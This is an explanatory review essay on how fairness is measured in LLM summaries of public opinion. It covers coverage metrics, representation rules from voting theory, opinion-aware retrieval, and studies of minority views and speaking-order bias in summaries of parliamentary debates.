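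It is also hard to name the fairest model. Gemma 2 27B had the best overall score on Equal Coverage, and Llama 2 70B had the best on Coverage Parity. The paper's abstract names Claude 3 Sonnet, which has the best average of the two overall scores. These overall scores use results rescaled to run from 0 to 1 on each dataset, which magnifies small gaps. On Amazon reviews, for example, the best and worst models had Equal Coverage scores of 0.068 and 0.088.

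The choice of standard makes a larger difference. When the researchers scored the same models on proportional shares, GPT-3.5 ranked as the fairest. For individual summaries by four of the models, the correlation between scores on the two standards was mostly close to zero, so a developer who improves a model on one standard can't assume it has improved on the other.

### The human check

To see which standard people agree with, Li and colleagues picked 25 GPT-3.5 summaries of Amazon reviews on which the two measures disagreed. Three annotators judged whether each summary leaned positive, leaned negative or was fair. The majority judgement matched Equal Coverage in 17 cases and proportional shares in 8.

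However, the instructions favoured coverage. Annotators had to work out what percentage of the distinct positive opinions and of the distinct negative ones the summary mentioned, and call the summary fair if the two percentages were about equal. This definition ignores how much text each side gets, so a proportional measure could match it only by coincidence. The researchers claim only that Equal Coverage fits their own definition of fairness, and the experiment doesn't show that readers would choose that definition.

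The instructions also don't quite match Equal Coverage, because they treat a complaint in one review the same as a complaint in five, whereas Equal Coverage gives more weight to the complaint that five people made. The annotators worked with a list of opinions that GPT-3.5 had extracted from the reviews. GPT-3.5 had also written the summaries, so if it overlooked an opinion in both tasks, the annotators could easily have missed it too.

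Coverage Parity identified the same overrepresented sentiment as the annotators in 95% of 5,000 random resamples, compared with 5% for an earlier measure based on proportional shares. Resampling adds no new human judgements, so this result has the same weaknesses as the original human evaluation.

### Errors in detecting support

Equal Coverage is only as good as the entailment model used to determine which comments support which sentences. Li and colleagues write that they couldn't check the model's accuracy on reviews or tweets because they knew of no suitable data. Malon had already published some for reviews. Crowd workers had judged whether an Amazon review mostly implied a sentence from a summary, for 1,920 pairs of reviews and sentences.

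The best automatic method in that test used the same kind of entailment model as Equal Coverage. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences, was about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. But it reached 80% only when Malon counted any probability above 0.04 as support. People accept that a review supports a sentence even when the model assigns a low probability to entailment.

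Equal Coverage averages the raw probabilities without such a threshold. A review that people would judge to support a sentence might therefore add 0.05 to the total instead of 1. If negative reviewers tend to use plainer words, closer to those of the summary, the model could give them higher coverage even when the summary treats both groups alike.

Political writing may be harder still. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, built 370 summaries of political opinion articles from known mixtures of supported and unsupported points. SummaC, which uses an entailment model, had almost no correlation (−0.02) with the true share of supported points. AlignScore, a model that scores how well one text supports another, reached 0.65, and a language model with grading instructions reached 0.71. The test used whole summaries, which are probably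 harder for an entailment model than the single-fact sentences in Equal Coverage.

Li and colleagues repeated their calculations with two other entailment models and compared the rankings of language models. Most rankings agreed fairly well, but on political tweets the original Coverage Parity ranking had correlations of −0.13 and 0.01 with the other two. The choice of entailment model therefore almost entirely determines which language model ranks as leaning least on political tweets. The researchers don't report whether the leftward lean also changed direction.

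### What counts as one point

The score also depends on how finely GPT-3.5 splits the summary. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that FActScore, which measures how much of a text reliable sources support, likewise changed with the method used to split the text into claims.

The effect can be large. Summary A scores 0.13 only if each of the 40 safety comments supports all four safety sentences and those sentences differ enough to pass the filter for repeats. If the safety sentences restate each other, the filter leaves one sentence about safety and one about cleaner air. Summary A then has five sentences, with coverage of 0.200 for supporters and 0.187 for opponents, and its score falls to 0.007.

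The safety sentences might instead give four separate details, such as speeding and poor crossings, each from ten of the comments. If the three sentences about cleaner air divide in the same way, each supporter's comment supports only one sentence in ten, and A scores 0.003. B still ranks above A in all these cases, but its lead can be large or negligible.

People also disagree on where one point ends and another begins. Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, re-examined a dataset in which annotators had matched arguments to short key points. New annotators judged that only 68% of the matched arguments shared the key point's reasoning. They also found that nearly half of the key points were redundant.

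One set of key points in favour of compulsory childhood vaccination included saving lives, protecting other people and preventing the spread of disease. An annotator merged these into one point about saving lives but kept the suffering of sick children separate. Someone else could reasonably separate a parent's wish to protect their own child from a duty to protect others. Because only one annotator worked on each topic in the test of shared reasoning, these figures partly reflect individual judgement.

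### Groups, vague summaries and missing numbers

Equal Coverage compares group averages, so it can miss people left out within a group. If the council's summary has one sentence each on safety, deliveries and disabled access, it covers 40 of the 70 supporters (57%) and 18 of the 30 opponents (60%). The summary gets an almost perfect score of 0.005 when the groups are the two sides, even though it omits the concerns of 42 residents. When the groups are the six viewpoints, it scores 0.17, which is worse than Summary A's 0.13 for the two sides.

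Summary B scores 0 however the council groups the residents, because it covers every comment equally. Giving each side an equal share of the text lacks this advantage, because combining or dividing categories changes the share each side should get. But the advantage applies only to summaries that cover everyone equally, and few short summaries of real consultations will do that.

The measure also doesn't account for how much a summary covers. "Residents commented on the closure" would score 0, because every comment supports it. A summary made entirely of invented claims would also score 0, because no comment supports any of them.

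Low coverage may explain why, in Li and colleagues' tests, summaries made of randomly chosen sentences scored as well as or better than every language model on all five datasets. For the tweets about a target, the random summaries scored 0.013 and the best language model scored 0.025, where lower is better. A sentence copied from one of 30 tweets may have no support from the other 29, which would leave coverage close to zero for both sides and the gap between them small. Comparing Equal Coverage scores is therefore most informative when the summaries have similar overall coverage.

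Finally, Equal Coverage doesn't test whether readers can tell how common each view is. Summary B has a perfect score of 0 but doesn't show that supporters outnumber opponents. The council could add "70 of the 100 residents support the closure", but the score wouldn't change because no single comment implies that sentence.

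## Room for small minorities and signs of how common a view is

Summary B has a sentence for every viewpoint because there are only six. A consultation with 50,000 responses can contain hundreds, so whoever summarises it has to decide how many people must hold a view for the summary to include it. Readers also need some sign of how common each view is.

### When a group is large enough

Voting theorists treat the first problem as an election in which the candidates are statements. Each person approves as many statements as they like, and a fixed number, *k*, win places. With *n* people, there is one place for every *n*/*k* people. A standard called justified representation applies to any group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve some common statement. It requires that at least one member of the group approves a statement that was selected.

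Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, apply this standard to online discussions where organisers pass a few of the participants' statements on to experts, decision-makers or the next round. The standard can be applied without labels such as gender or party, because people form a group by approving the same statement.

With six places for 100 residents, *n*/*k* is 16.7, so a group in the street example needs 17 members to have a claim. Suppose first that residents approve only statements about the point they raised themselves. The 40 who mentioned safety and the 30 who mentioned cleaner air each have a claim. No group of opponents does, because the largest has only 12 members. A summary could therefore leave out all opposition and still meet the standard, although 30 residents oppose the closure.

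The result changes if at least 17 opponents would sign one statement, such as "The council should keep the street open to cars". If all 30 would sign it, a summary whose only opposing statement is about deliveries fails, because the other 18 opponents are enough to have a claim. The summary passes if any second opposing statement is added, since at most 16 opponents would then be unrepresented.

The two residents who worry about ambulances are not guaranteed a place in the summary either way. A longer summary lowers the threshold, but too slowly to help them. Deliveries would qualify on their own in a summary with nine places, bus journeys with ten, disabled access with 17 and ambulances only with 50.

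The council can't tell from the comments whether 17 opponents would sign the same statement, because nobody has asked them. Online deliberation platforms such as Remesh and Polis collect this information by having participants vote on one another's statements.

### Balancing the places

A few popular statements can satisfy justified representation, which then places no limit on the rest of the selection. Hafid and colleagues cite earlier research in which programs chose eight opinions and one or two were usually enough to meet the standard, leaving about three-quarters of the selection unconstrained.

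Suppose two cyclists approve two statements about cycle lanes, a driver approves two statements about parking, and the summary has room for three statements. Choosing one cycling statement and both parking statements meets the standard, since everyone approves at least one of the chosen statements. But two of the three statements then reflect the view of the driver, who is only a third of the group.

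Balanced justified representation prevents this by assigning each person to one selected statement, with the numbers per statement as equal as possible. A group of *n*/*k* or more people who all approve the same statement can object if none of them is assigned to a statement they approve. In this example, only one person is assigned to each statement, so one of the cyclists must be assigned to a parking statement and can object. Selecting two cycling statements and one parking statement would satisfy everybody.

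Hafid and colleagues' formal definition is stricter because it requires someone in the group to be matched to the exact statement the group shares. If the definition is taken literally, no selection could meet it in this example, since the driver approves two statements and can be matched to only one. The program they tested is more lenient and matches people to statements they approve where it can.

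In the street example, each of the six statements is assigned 16 or 17 residents, so the safety sentence in Summary B can cover at most 17 of the 40 residents who raised safety. The other 23 must be assigned to points they didn't make, and there are enough of them to object. Summary B therefore fails the balanced standard, despite its perfect score on Equal Coverage. To pass, it would need a second statement on safety. That statement might repeat the first and represent nobody new, which is the same problem that made proportional shares wasteful.

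Hafid and colleagues' third version, DiverseBJR, avoids near-duplicates when it can do so without upsetting the balance. It compares two statements by the fraction of people who voted differently on them. Shared disapproval therefore counts as similarity, so the separate concerns of small minorities can look almost identical. If residents approve only their own point, disabled access and late ambulances differ on just 8 votes out of 100. The researchers also set the cut-off very high, at 80%. All six viewpoints would then count as near-duplicates, since even safety and cleaner air differ on only 70 votes.

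### How the selection rules compared

Hafid and colleagues tested these rules on Remesh discussions about protest in the United States. Between 105 and 307 people answered each of six questions in their own words and voted on a few other people's answers. A model estimated the votes they hadn't cast. The researchers counted a person as unrepresented if they approved none of the selected statements.

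They compared the three representation rules with random selection and three other methods. One picked the statements with the most approvals. Another, called bridging, ranked each statement by its approval in whichever political group liked it least. The third picked statements that differed from one another as much as possible.

Two of the questions divided people enough to make selection difficult. On these, the representation rules left the fewest people unrepresented when there were few places, and DiverseBJR usually did best with two or three. Picking the most approved statements did no better than picking at random, and sometimes did worse. Popular statements often appeal to the same people, so the second and third may add few new supporters. Bridging did better than popularity but requires knowing everyone's politics. With more places, the method based on difference sometimes beat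 both justified representation and its balanced version. No method came first on every measure.

The measure suits the representation rules because it counts a person who approves one statement in ten as fully represented. It doesn't show whether that statement expresses their main concern.

The researchers repeated the test with 174 groups of five people in the UK who had voted on all of their group's statements. The results were similar, except that picking the most approved statement worked best when there was only one place. This follows from the rules, although the researchers call it unexpected. With one place, a subgroup has a claim only if it includes everyone, so the representation programs choose at random unless everyone approves the same statement. Picking the most approved statement always leaves the fewest people unrepresented.

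GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, was also asked to choose representative statements. It sometimes returned fewer than requested, so the main comparison excludes it.

### Auditing a finished summary

Justified representation is a pass-or-fail test for a summary. In *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters (2026) estimate how much influence each person had on a selection, even if nobody knows how the selection was made. They imagine that each selected statement costs one unit of money and that people pay only for statements they approve.

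Suppose each sentence in Summary B counts as one unit of influence, divided equally among the residents who raised its point. Each of the 40 residents who raised safety then gets 0.025 units, and each of the two who raised ambulances gets 0.5. The average is 0.06, so by this measure the ambulance residents each had more than eight times the average influence.

People can also have money left over, because they may approve only statements that too few others support. But the supporters of a rejected statement can't have more than one unit left between them, or they could have bought it. A person's budget is what they spend plus what they have left. If equal budgets fit these conditions, the selection gives people roughly equal influence. Many sets of budgets can fit the same selection, so the researchers compared three ways of choosing one.

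The researchers tried the method on 75 comments that residents had posted on Polis about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. A summarising program based on a technique from 1990 picked ten of them as a summary. The researchers had sorted the comments by topic, and the summary was unbalanced. Infrastructure and transit made up 21% of the comments but were missing from the summary. Urban planning and the environment made up 16% of the comments and half the summary, and education and youth made up 9% of the comments and 30% of the summary.

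With 75 comments and ten places, a group needs at least eight people to qualify for justified representation. About 16 comments concerned infrastructure and transit, which was enough, but their writers qualified only if at least eight of them would approve the same statement.

One of the three methods makes budgets as equal as possible, and it hardly detected the imbalance. The other two gave below-average budgets to 40 and 35 of the 75 comments. Their average budgets for education and youth were 0.36 and 0.29, while both averaged 0.12 for infrastructure and transit, the neglected topic. The average for all comments should be about 0.13 if influence is equal, so infrastructure and transit seems only slightly short, partly because budgets include money that people couldn't spend. The individual budgets were more informative, and pointed to calls for better traffic flow and better internet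 service as underrepresented.

Boehmer and colleagues had no votes for this test, so they treated each comment as approving every other comment that was similar enough in meaning, based on a language model's numerical representations of the text. This rule could count "Build more cycle lanes" and "Stop building cycle lanes" as approving each other. The researchers noticed some odd approvals and present the test as exploratory.

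### One good reason

All these methods depend on how many people support a statement. A councillor may care less about how many residents mentioned ambulances than about whether they are right. If the closure would delay ambulances, that is worth knowing even if only two comments mention it.

US law takes this approach to public comments on proposed federal regulations. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments". According to *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, for decades courts had considered an agency's responses when judging whether a regulation was arbitrary. *Perez* was the first case in which the Supreme Court described responding as a procedural duty.

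A comment doesn't become significant because many people send it. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, tells the public that one well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters. The NRC, the nuclear regulator, advises commenters that "the comment process is not a vote".

Agencies don't have to answer every comment. The National Law Review quotes a 1973 appeals court ruling that a comment must pass "a threshold requirement of materiality" before an agency's failure to respond matters. Under a test like this, the two residents would have a strong case if they showed that the closure would delay ambulances by three minutes. A comment that only repeated what 40 others had written about safety would add little.

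This protects small minorities better than any numerical threshold, but only if they give a reason that officials consider material. The agency that proposed the regulation makes that judgement first, although a court may later disagree. Voting rules need no such judgement, and they protect a large group even if its members explain themselves badly. The legal duty also concerns what an agency must answer in a response that can run to hundreds of pages, while a one-page summary may not have room for every material point.

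The council could combine the two approaches by filling most of the places according to support and keeping some for points that might change the decision, whoever raised them.

### Presence and prominence

A rule for allocating places determines only whether a view appears. A sentence the council adds to protect two residents can still give their view too much prominence.

Chatbots that answer questions such as "What do guests think of this hotel?" can leave out minority opinions and misstate how common an opinion is. Many use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds a few relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. If the search misses an opinion, the model is unlikely to mention it. The model also has little evidence, apart from those documents, of how common an opinion is.

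Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* that developers have built RAG systems for questions with one right answer. More evidence should reduce uncertainty about a tax rate, but if business owners disagree about whether the rate is fair, their disagreement is part of the answer and more evidence shouldn't reduce it. The researchers reviewed 36 sets of test questions for RAG systems and found only one that tested how well systems combine opinions.

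They propose that a system should minimise the sum of three quantities:

- the distance between the opinions in the whole population and those in the retrieved documents;
- the distance between the opinions in the population and those a reader would infer from the answer;
- the largest such gap between population and documents for any demographic group.

Developers can give the second and third more or less weight. The second defines prominence without counting words. Suppose a councillor judges support by the number of sentences. They would correctly infer from Summary A that 70% of residents support the closure, but from Summary B they would infer 33%.

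Stating the true count at the start of Summary B would correct this impression. A summary can include minority viewpoints without exaggerating how common they are, as long as its count is right. Some prompts make a model count opinions before it writes.

Agrawal and colleagues built Opinion-Aware RAG, which changes how documents are searched. Before anyone asks a question, a language model splits each document by subject and labels the sentiment, its strength and some facts about the writer. They tested the system on a forum for online sellers and on reviews of three hotels. With 20 retrieved documents, the distance between the sentiment of those documents and that of the whole collection fell by 18% on the forum and by 24% to 48% on the hotels. They didn't measure what readers infer.

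Five people then compared 48 pairs of answers about the forum and preferred the new system's answer in 79.2% of cases. They were the researchers' colleagues at Amazon, and their preference doesn't show that the new system's answers gave them an accurate idea of how common each opinion was.

The researchers also treated a wider spread of sentiment as an improvement, but a wider spread isn't always more accurate. A set of half glowing and half furious reviews has a very wide spread regardless of what most guests think. In one comparison, splitting the documents by subject without adding the labels produced an even wider spread than the full system did, so the labels may not account for much of the gain.

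### Why search can hide a minority

Some of the same researchers developed *WARP*, which chooses documents to match the distribution of opinion. An ordinary search program turns the question and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the documents closest to the question. It doesn't account for how many people hold each opinion. The researchers argue that reviews expressing the majority opinion tend to resemble one another, so if one is close to the question, many others are too, and they fill the top results.

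One example is a hotel where 60% of reviewers are satisfied and 40% complain about noise. If the search returns only positive reviews, every sentence in the answer can be accurate and have a source, yet the reader never learns about the noise.

Asking for more varied documents doesn't reliably solve this. Two guests who disagree about breakfast may use nearly the same words, so a program that avoids similar texts could discard one of their reviews. Asking for variety also doesn't specify how many reviews of each kind to include, so a program can find one of each without reflecting how common each kind is.

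*WARP* sets a target by placing each document on a seven-point scale from −30 (strongly negative) to +30 (strongly positive). It then uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, which measures how much opinion would have to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. For each point except the last, it compares the share of documents at or below that point in the two distributions. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences, multiplied by 10, the gap between points.

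Suppose 60% of the hotel's reviews are at +20 and 40% are at −20, and a search returns five reviews, all at +20. At each of −20, −10, 0 and +10, the share of reviews at or below that score is 0.4 for the hotel and 0 for the search results. The two shares are equal at −30 and +20. The distance is 4 × 0.4 × 10 = 16, which is the same as moving 40% of the reviews by 40 points.

| Five reviews returned | Distance from the hotel's reviews |
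|---|---|
| Three at +20, two at −20 | 0 |
| Three at +20, two at −10 | 4 |
| Four at +20, one at −20 | 8 |
| Five at +20 | 16 |
| Three at +20, two at +30 | 20 |

A measure that ignored the order of the scale would score the second and last rows the same, because both put two reviews at a point where the hotel has none. The Wasserstein distance penalizes replacing a strong complaint with a mild one much less than replacing it with extra praise.

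The simplest version of *WARP* starts with 200 search results and discards those that don't discuss the subject. It then adds one document at a time, choosing the one that brings the selection closest to the target. Another version, for collections with few relevant documents, keeps all 200 and balances relevance against distance from the target. If a kind of opinion is scarce in the results, *WARP* can also run another search for it.

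### Results on 156 queries

The researchers tested *WARP* on 156 queries about 26 subjects, such as hotel breakfasts and cars' fuel economy. The table shows results for 20 documents, using the version of *WARP* best suited to each collection.

| Collection | Distance, ordinary search | Distance, *WARP* | On-subject documents, ordinary search | On-subject documents, *WARP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller forum | 10.33 | 5.86 | 43% | 45% |
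| Hotel reviews | 13.60 | 2.76 | 40% | 94% |
| Car reviews | 13.33 | 4.14 | 27% | 86% |

The distance fell by between 43% and 80%, but not all of the drop came from recovering minority opinions. On the hotel reviews, limiting an ordinary search to documents about the right subject reduced the distance from 13.60 to 7.38. The same selection method with a measure that ignores the order of the scale gave 3.00, not much worse than *WARP*'s 2.76. Choosing relevant documents and having a target seem to matter more than which distance measure is used.

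The forum result is weaker than it looks because more than half the documents *WARP* selected there didn't discuss the subject of the query. A complaint about something else could therefore help match the share of complaints.

The choice of queries also makes ordinary search look worse. A third of the queries asked only for complaints or only for praise, but results were still scored against the full range of opinion. If someone asks for the biggest complaints about breakfast, a search that returns only complaints gives them what they wanted but would score badly.

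A language model supplied the sentiment labels for both the target and the scores, so its errors could have affected both. The researchers therefore compared the labels with hotel reviewers' star ratings. They calculated that *WARP* would reduce the distance by at least 47% even if the stars set the target.

These tests identify a minority by sentiment, and the researchers used only subjects where the less common sentiment made up at least 10% of opinions. A viewpoint held by 2% of people would get 0.4 of the 20 places, so matching the distribution could mean leaving it out. People with the same sentiment can also have different reasons for it, so a selection can match the overall split and still leave out whole viewpoints. Giving two sides proportional shares can have the same problem.

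Reviewers and people who answer consultations choose to take part. The researchers warn that a faithful summary of a biased sample can give that sample false authority.

### Changing the judges' instructions

*WARP* tested whether better searches led to better answers. A language model wrote answers from five documents per query, and five language models compared each answer with one based on an ordinary search. The simplest version of *WARP* won 51 comparisons, lost 8 and tied 97. It won 86% of the comparisons that had a winner, but only a third of the total.

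The researchers had asked the judges which answer better represented the full range of opinions in proportion, including minority views. This question combines presence and prominence, so the researchers repeated the judging with separate instructions for each.

To compare prominence, the researchers told the judges the true percentages and asked which answer's emphasis matched them better. They also told the judges that giving equal weight to a 10% minority and a 70% majority would be misleading. *WARP* beat ordinary search on 34% of queries, compared with 26% for a rival method that aims for varied sentiment and 35% for documents sampled in the correct proportions.

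For presence, the judges had to choose the answer with more distinct viewpoints, even if it gave rare ones too much space. *WARP* won on 38% of queries and the rival on 35%. *WARP*'s lead shrank from about 12 queries to about 5, and with ten documents per query, from six percentage points to two.

*WARP*'s advantage is therefore mainly in emphasis, so a developer who cares only whether every view appears would have little reason to prefer it. But the judges were all language models, and for the test of emphasis they had the correct percentages, while an ordinary reader has only the answer. To find out what readers infer, researchers would need to show people the answers without the percentages and ask them to estimate how common each opinion is.

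## Which minority views language models leave out

The two residents who worry about ambulances are easy to find because the street example has only 100 comments, already sorted by viewpoint. Comments in a real consultation come unsorted, so researchers need a way to identify minority views before they can check whether language models leave them out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* uses two methods, which pick out mostly different people.

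### Feeling outnumbered and being unusual

The paper's dataset, DeliberationBank, contains 3,000 opinions on ten public questions. A separate group of 300 people in the United States answered each question. Five questions have two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees. The other five are open, such as what people think of tipping. Eighteen language models summarised between 10 and 300 opinions at a time. DeliberationJudge, the small scoring model trained on 3,600 of the researchers' 4,500 human judgements, then estimated how well each summary represented each opinion.

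To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. They also asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US, and counted people as holding a minority view only if they answered yes, not if they were unsure.

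This definition depends on people's beliefs about what others think, which can be wrong. A resident who supports the street closure might feel outnumbered because all her neighbours oppose it, even though 70 of the 100 comments agree with her. The question was also about the whole country, while the summary covered only the 1,000 people who responded.

The other definition covers opinions that are statistically unusual in meaning, regardless of how the people who hold them see themselves. It would probably include the ambulance comments, as well as a comment from someone who supported the closure because lorries frighten her horse, even though she is on the majority side.

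The two groups overlap by less than 10%, but the summaries represented both less well than they represented everyone else. The gaps ranged from about 0.02 to 0.08 on DeliberationJudge's scale of 0 to 1, while dividing people at random produced gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002. Every model had a gap for people who said they were in a minority, which reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. In a wider check across all ten questions, the gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for random groups.

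### How large the gaps are

The scale makes these gaps look smaller than they are. People rated summaries from 1 to 5 and also compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers placed the comparisons on a range from −1 to 7. They then rescaled both sets of answers so that −1 became 0 and 7 became 1, so one point on the 1-to-5 scale is worth 0.125, and ratings from 1 to 5 span only 0.25 to 0.75.

A gap of 0.08 is therefore 0.64 of a rating point, as if about two in every three people in the minority had rated the summary one point lower. A gap of 0.02 is 0.16 of a point, or about one person in six, and the ten-question figure of 0.036 is 0.29 of a point. The best and worst of the 18 models differed by between 0.05 and 0.1 in how well they represented people. On tariffs, being in the minority could reduce how well a summary represents someone by about as much as having a very weak model write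 it.

The same average gap could come from a summary that omits a few people's views completely or one that treats many people's views too briefly, so the average doesn't show how many people were left out. A resident worried about ambulances would presumably give a summary that never mentions them a lower rating than one that gives them a sentence. A summary that said only that some residents had "practical concerns" might get a rating in between.

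Whether the gap is a fault also depends on the standard. Members of a small group might reasonably feel less well represented under proportional shares, while under Equal Coverage, a consistent gap would be a fault. The researchers asked the models for an overall summary with percentages instead of numbers of people, and gave no guidance about minority views, so the gaps show what models do by default.

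### How far to trust the judge

DeliberationJudge's scores have a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings, so they can't reliably predict what one person will think of one summary. But comparing groups takes less precision, because random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of opinions. The gaps between random groups were tiny, which suggests that the errors did cancel out.

Systematic errors don't cancel out. DeliberationJudge was trained on 3,600 examples, few of which can have involved any particular unusual opinion. It might miss such an opinion in a summary that its holder would find acceptable, which would create a gap even if the summaries were fair.

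This objection mainly affects the statistical definition. Few of the people who called themselves a minority wrote anything statistically unusual, yet the summaries scored worse for them too. A test without the judge would be more convincing. The 4,500 people who rated summaries had also written their own opinions, so researchers could check whether people with unusual opinions gave different ratings from everyone else.

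DeliberationJudge is much less reliable on subjects it wasn't trained on. Its correlation with people's ratings of how well a summary represented them fell from 0.47 to 0.20 on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working. This doesn't undermine the main results, because tariffs and AI were both among its training subjects. But a council that wanted to use it on comments about a street closure would have to test it first.

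It is also a poor guide to which model represents people best. For the five models whose summaries people had rated, its ranking on this measure correlated at 0.60 with the human ranking. A random order of five models would match the human ranking at least that closely about one time in six.

### Omitting a speaker and misreporting one

Researchers can check a summary of a parliamentary debate against what each speaker said, without deciding who is in a minority. Cunningham and colleagues did this for 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 people from seven party groups. They chose this period because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its debates. Five models wrote the summaries: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

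Their speaker-by-speaker test uses a second model to extract what the summary attributes to each person. It gave almost the same score to both faulty summaries of the doughnut debate, even though one swapped John's and Paul's opinions and the other left out Ringo.

The researchers split BERTScore into recall and precision to tell these faults apart. Recall measures how much of a speaker's speech appears in the summary, and precision measures how much of what the summary attributes to the speaker matches the speech. Ringo's recall is zero because the summary contains nothing from him. When the summary attributes Paul's opinion to John, John's precision falls as well.

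The summary attributes nothing to Ringo, so his precision is undefined. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1, the highest possible score, which means that leaving speakers out can raise their party's average. Suppose two parties each have ten speakers, and everyone the summary mentions has a precision of 0.6. If the summary mentions all ten speakers from one party, that party averages 0.6. If it omits five from the other, that party averages 0.8, so its members seem more accurately reported only because half of them are missing.

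The extraction step seems reliable. Three people checked what the model had extracted for 30 speakers and judged it accurate 96% of the time. The researchers also repeated the step with different models on 147 speeches, and the scores from any two models correlated at 0.74 or higher.

The test doesn't check whether a summary keeps each argument connected to the proposal it supports or attacks. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) proposes a way to check this by mapping the arguments around each proposal in the debate and comparing them with those in the summary. The paper applies this method only to a sample of European Parliament debates, as a proof of concept.

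### Speaking in the middle

Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's scores to show how they changed over a debate. The table gives the scores that these curves predict for someone speaking at the start, halfway through and at the end. The "one step" columns are for summaries that the model wrote directly from the whole debate, and the "staged" columns are for the researchers' alternative method.

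| Model | Start, one step | Middle, one step | End, one step | Start, staged | Middle, staged | End, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

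In one-step summaries, the Claude models represented the earliest speakers much better than the other speakers. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the last speakers and often left out those in the middle completely. GPT-5 represented later speakers slightly less well but had no significant dip for those in the middle.

The instruction to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on any model's order bias, but it made GPT-5's summaries less faithful overall. The predicted score for the earliest speakers fell from 0.50 to 0.32.

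The staged method breaks the work into smaller tasks:

1. The model summarises each speech separately, using a template with a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, their arguments, their proposals and two or three quotations.
2. It gathers the positions from all the speeches and summarises them, then does the same for the issues, the arguments and the proposals.
3. It combines these four summaries into one.

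In the first stage, the model gives every speech its full attention, wherever it came in the debate. Later stages use short notes in a common format, which are easier to compare than raw speeches.

This made all five models represent speakers more evenly, but not always by representing the neglected speakers better. With Claude Sonnet 4, the score for the middle of the debate rose from 0.17 to 0.26, while the score for the start fell from 0.46 to 0.38. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the middle score rose by only 0.03 and the start score fell by 0.09, so most of the improvement came from representing the first speakers less well. Phi-4's score for the middle nearly doubled but was still very low, at 0.15.

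A shorter version, which skips the second stage and combines the notes on each speech directly, made the two small models more biased. For Phi-4, the curve predicts a score of 0.55 for the last speakers and 0.08 for those in the middle. So working in stages isn't enough by itself, at least with small models, and sorting the material by type before combining it seems to matter.

### Language and party

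Summaries were also less faithful to speakers of languages with fewer Wikipedia articles. The researchers used the number of articles to estimate how much text a model was likely to have seen in each language. The effect was smaller than that of speaking order. It was clearest in the Claude models, and staging generally didn't help. In the small models it was undetectable, because speakers in the middle of a debate scored close to zero whatever their language.

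Cunningham and colleagues expected the penalty to disappear when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, but it didn't. They suggest that the translations had already lost some meaning, because the Parliament often translated speeches through a third language. Some of the apparent penalty could also be a scoring error, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. BERTScore compared the English summaries with speeches in their original languages, using a model that may be weaker in the less common ones.

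Speakers from left-of-centre parties scored better than others in the Claude models' summaries and in Phi-4's staged summaries. The advantage was mainly in recall, meaning that the summaries included more of what these speakers had said. Phi-4's one-step summaries left out too many people for a comparison between parties.

The researchers conclude that the bias comes more from omission than from misreporting. Setting precision to 1 for omitted speakers makes this less certain, because it raises the precision of whichever parties the summaries neglect and could hide some misreporting. The comparison adjusts for when people spoke but not for how long or specific their speeches were. If left-of-centre members made more concrete proposals in these debates, a summariser with no political preference might include more of what they said.

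### Why a view goes missing

Rarity is the most obvious explanation for the gaps in DeliberationBank. The gap was larger on tariffs than on AI, and the researchers think this is because fewer people described themselves as a minority on tariffs. Summaries also scored better when opinions were concentrated, as on tipping, than when they were scattered, as on internet influencers. But the tariff and AI questions differ in other ways (one has two sides and the other is open), so comparing them can't isolate the effect of rarity. A cleaner test would keep the ambulance comment word for word and vary how many of the 100 residents sent it.

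A view's position in the input text could also matter, but the evidence conflicts. The current version of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports in an appendix that changing the order of the opinions had no meaningful effect. But its introduction lists order bias among the findings, and Stanford's web page for the paper carries an older abstract that makes the same claim. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) repeats it, citing the paper as evidence that summaries are sensitive to input order. The appendix is the better source because it reports the actual test. *When Bigger Isn't Better* likewise found no significant effect from putting news articles in four different orders.

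These results are compatible with the strong order effects in summaries of European Parliament debates, because the studies measured different things. Cunningham and colleagues looked for every speaker by name, so a summary that skipped a speech got no credit for that speaker. In a collection of opinions, many people make the same point. A summary will still mention safety if the model misses two of the 40 comments about it, but the viewpoint about ambulances disappears if the model misses the only two comments that express it. Position and rarity can therefore combine, so that uneven attention does the most harm to points that only one or two people make.

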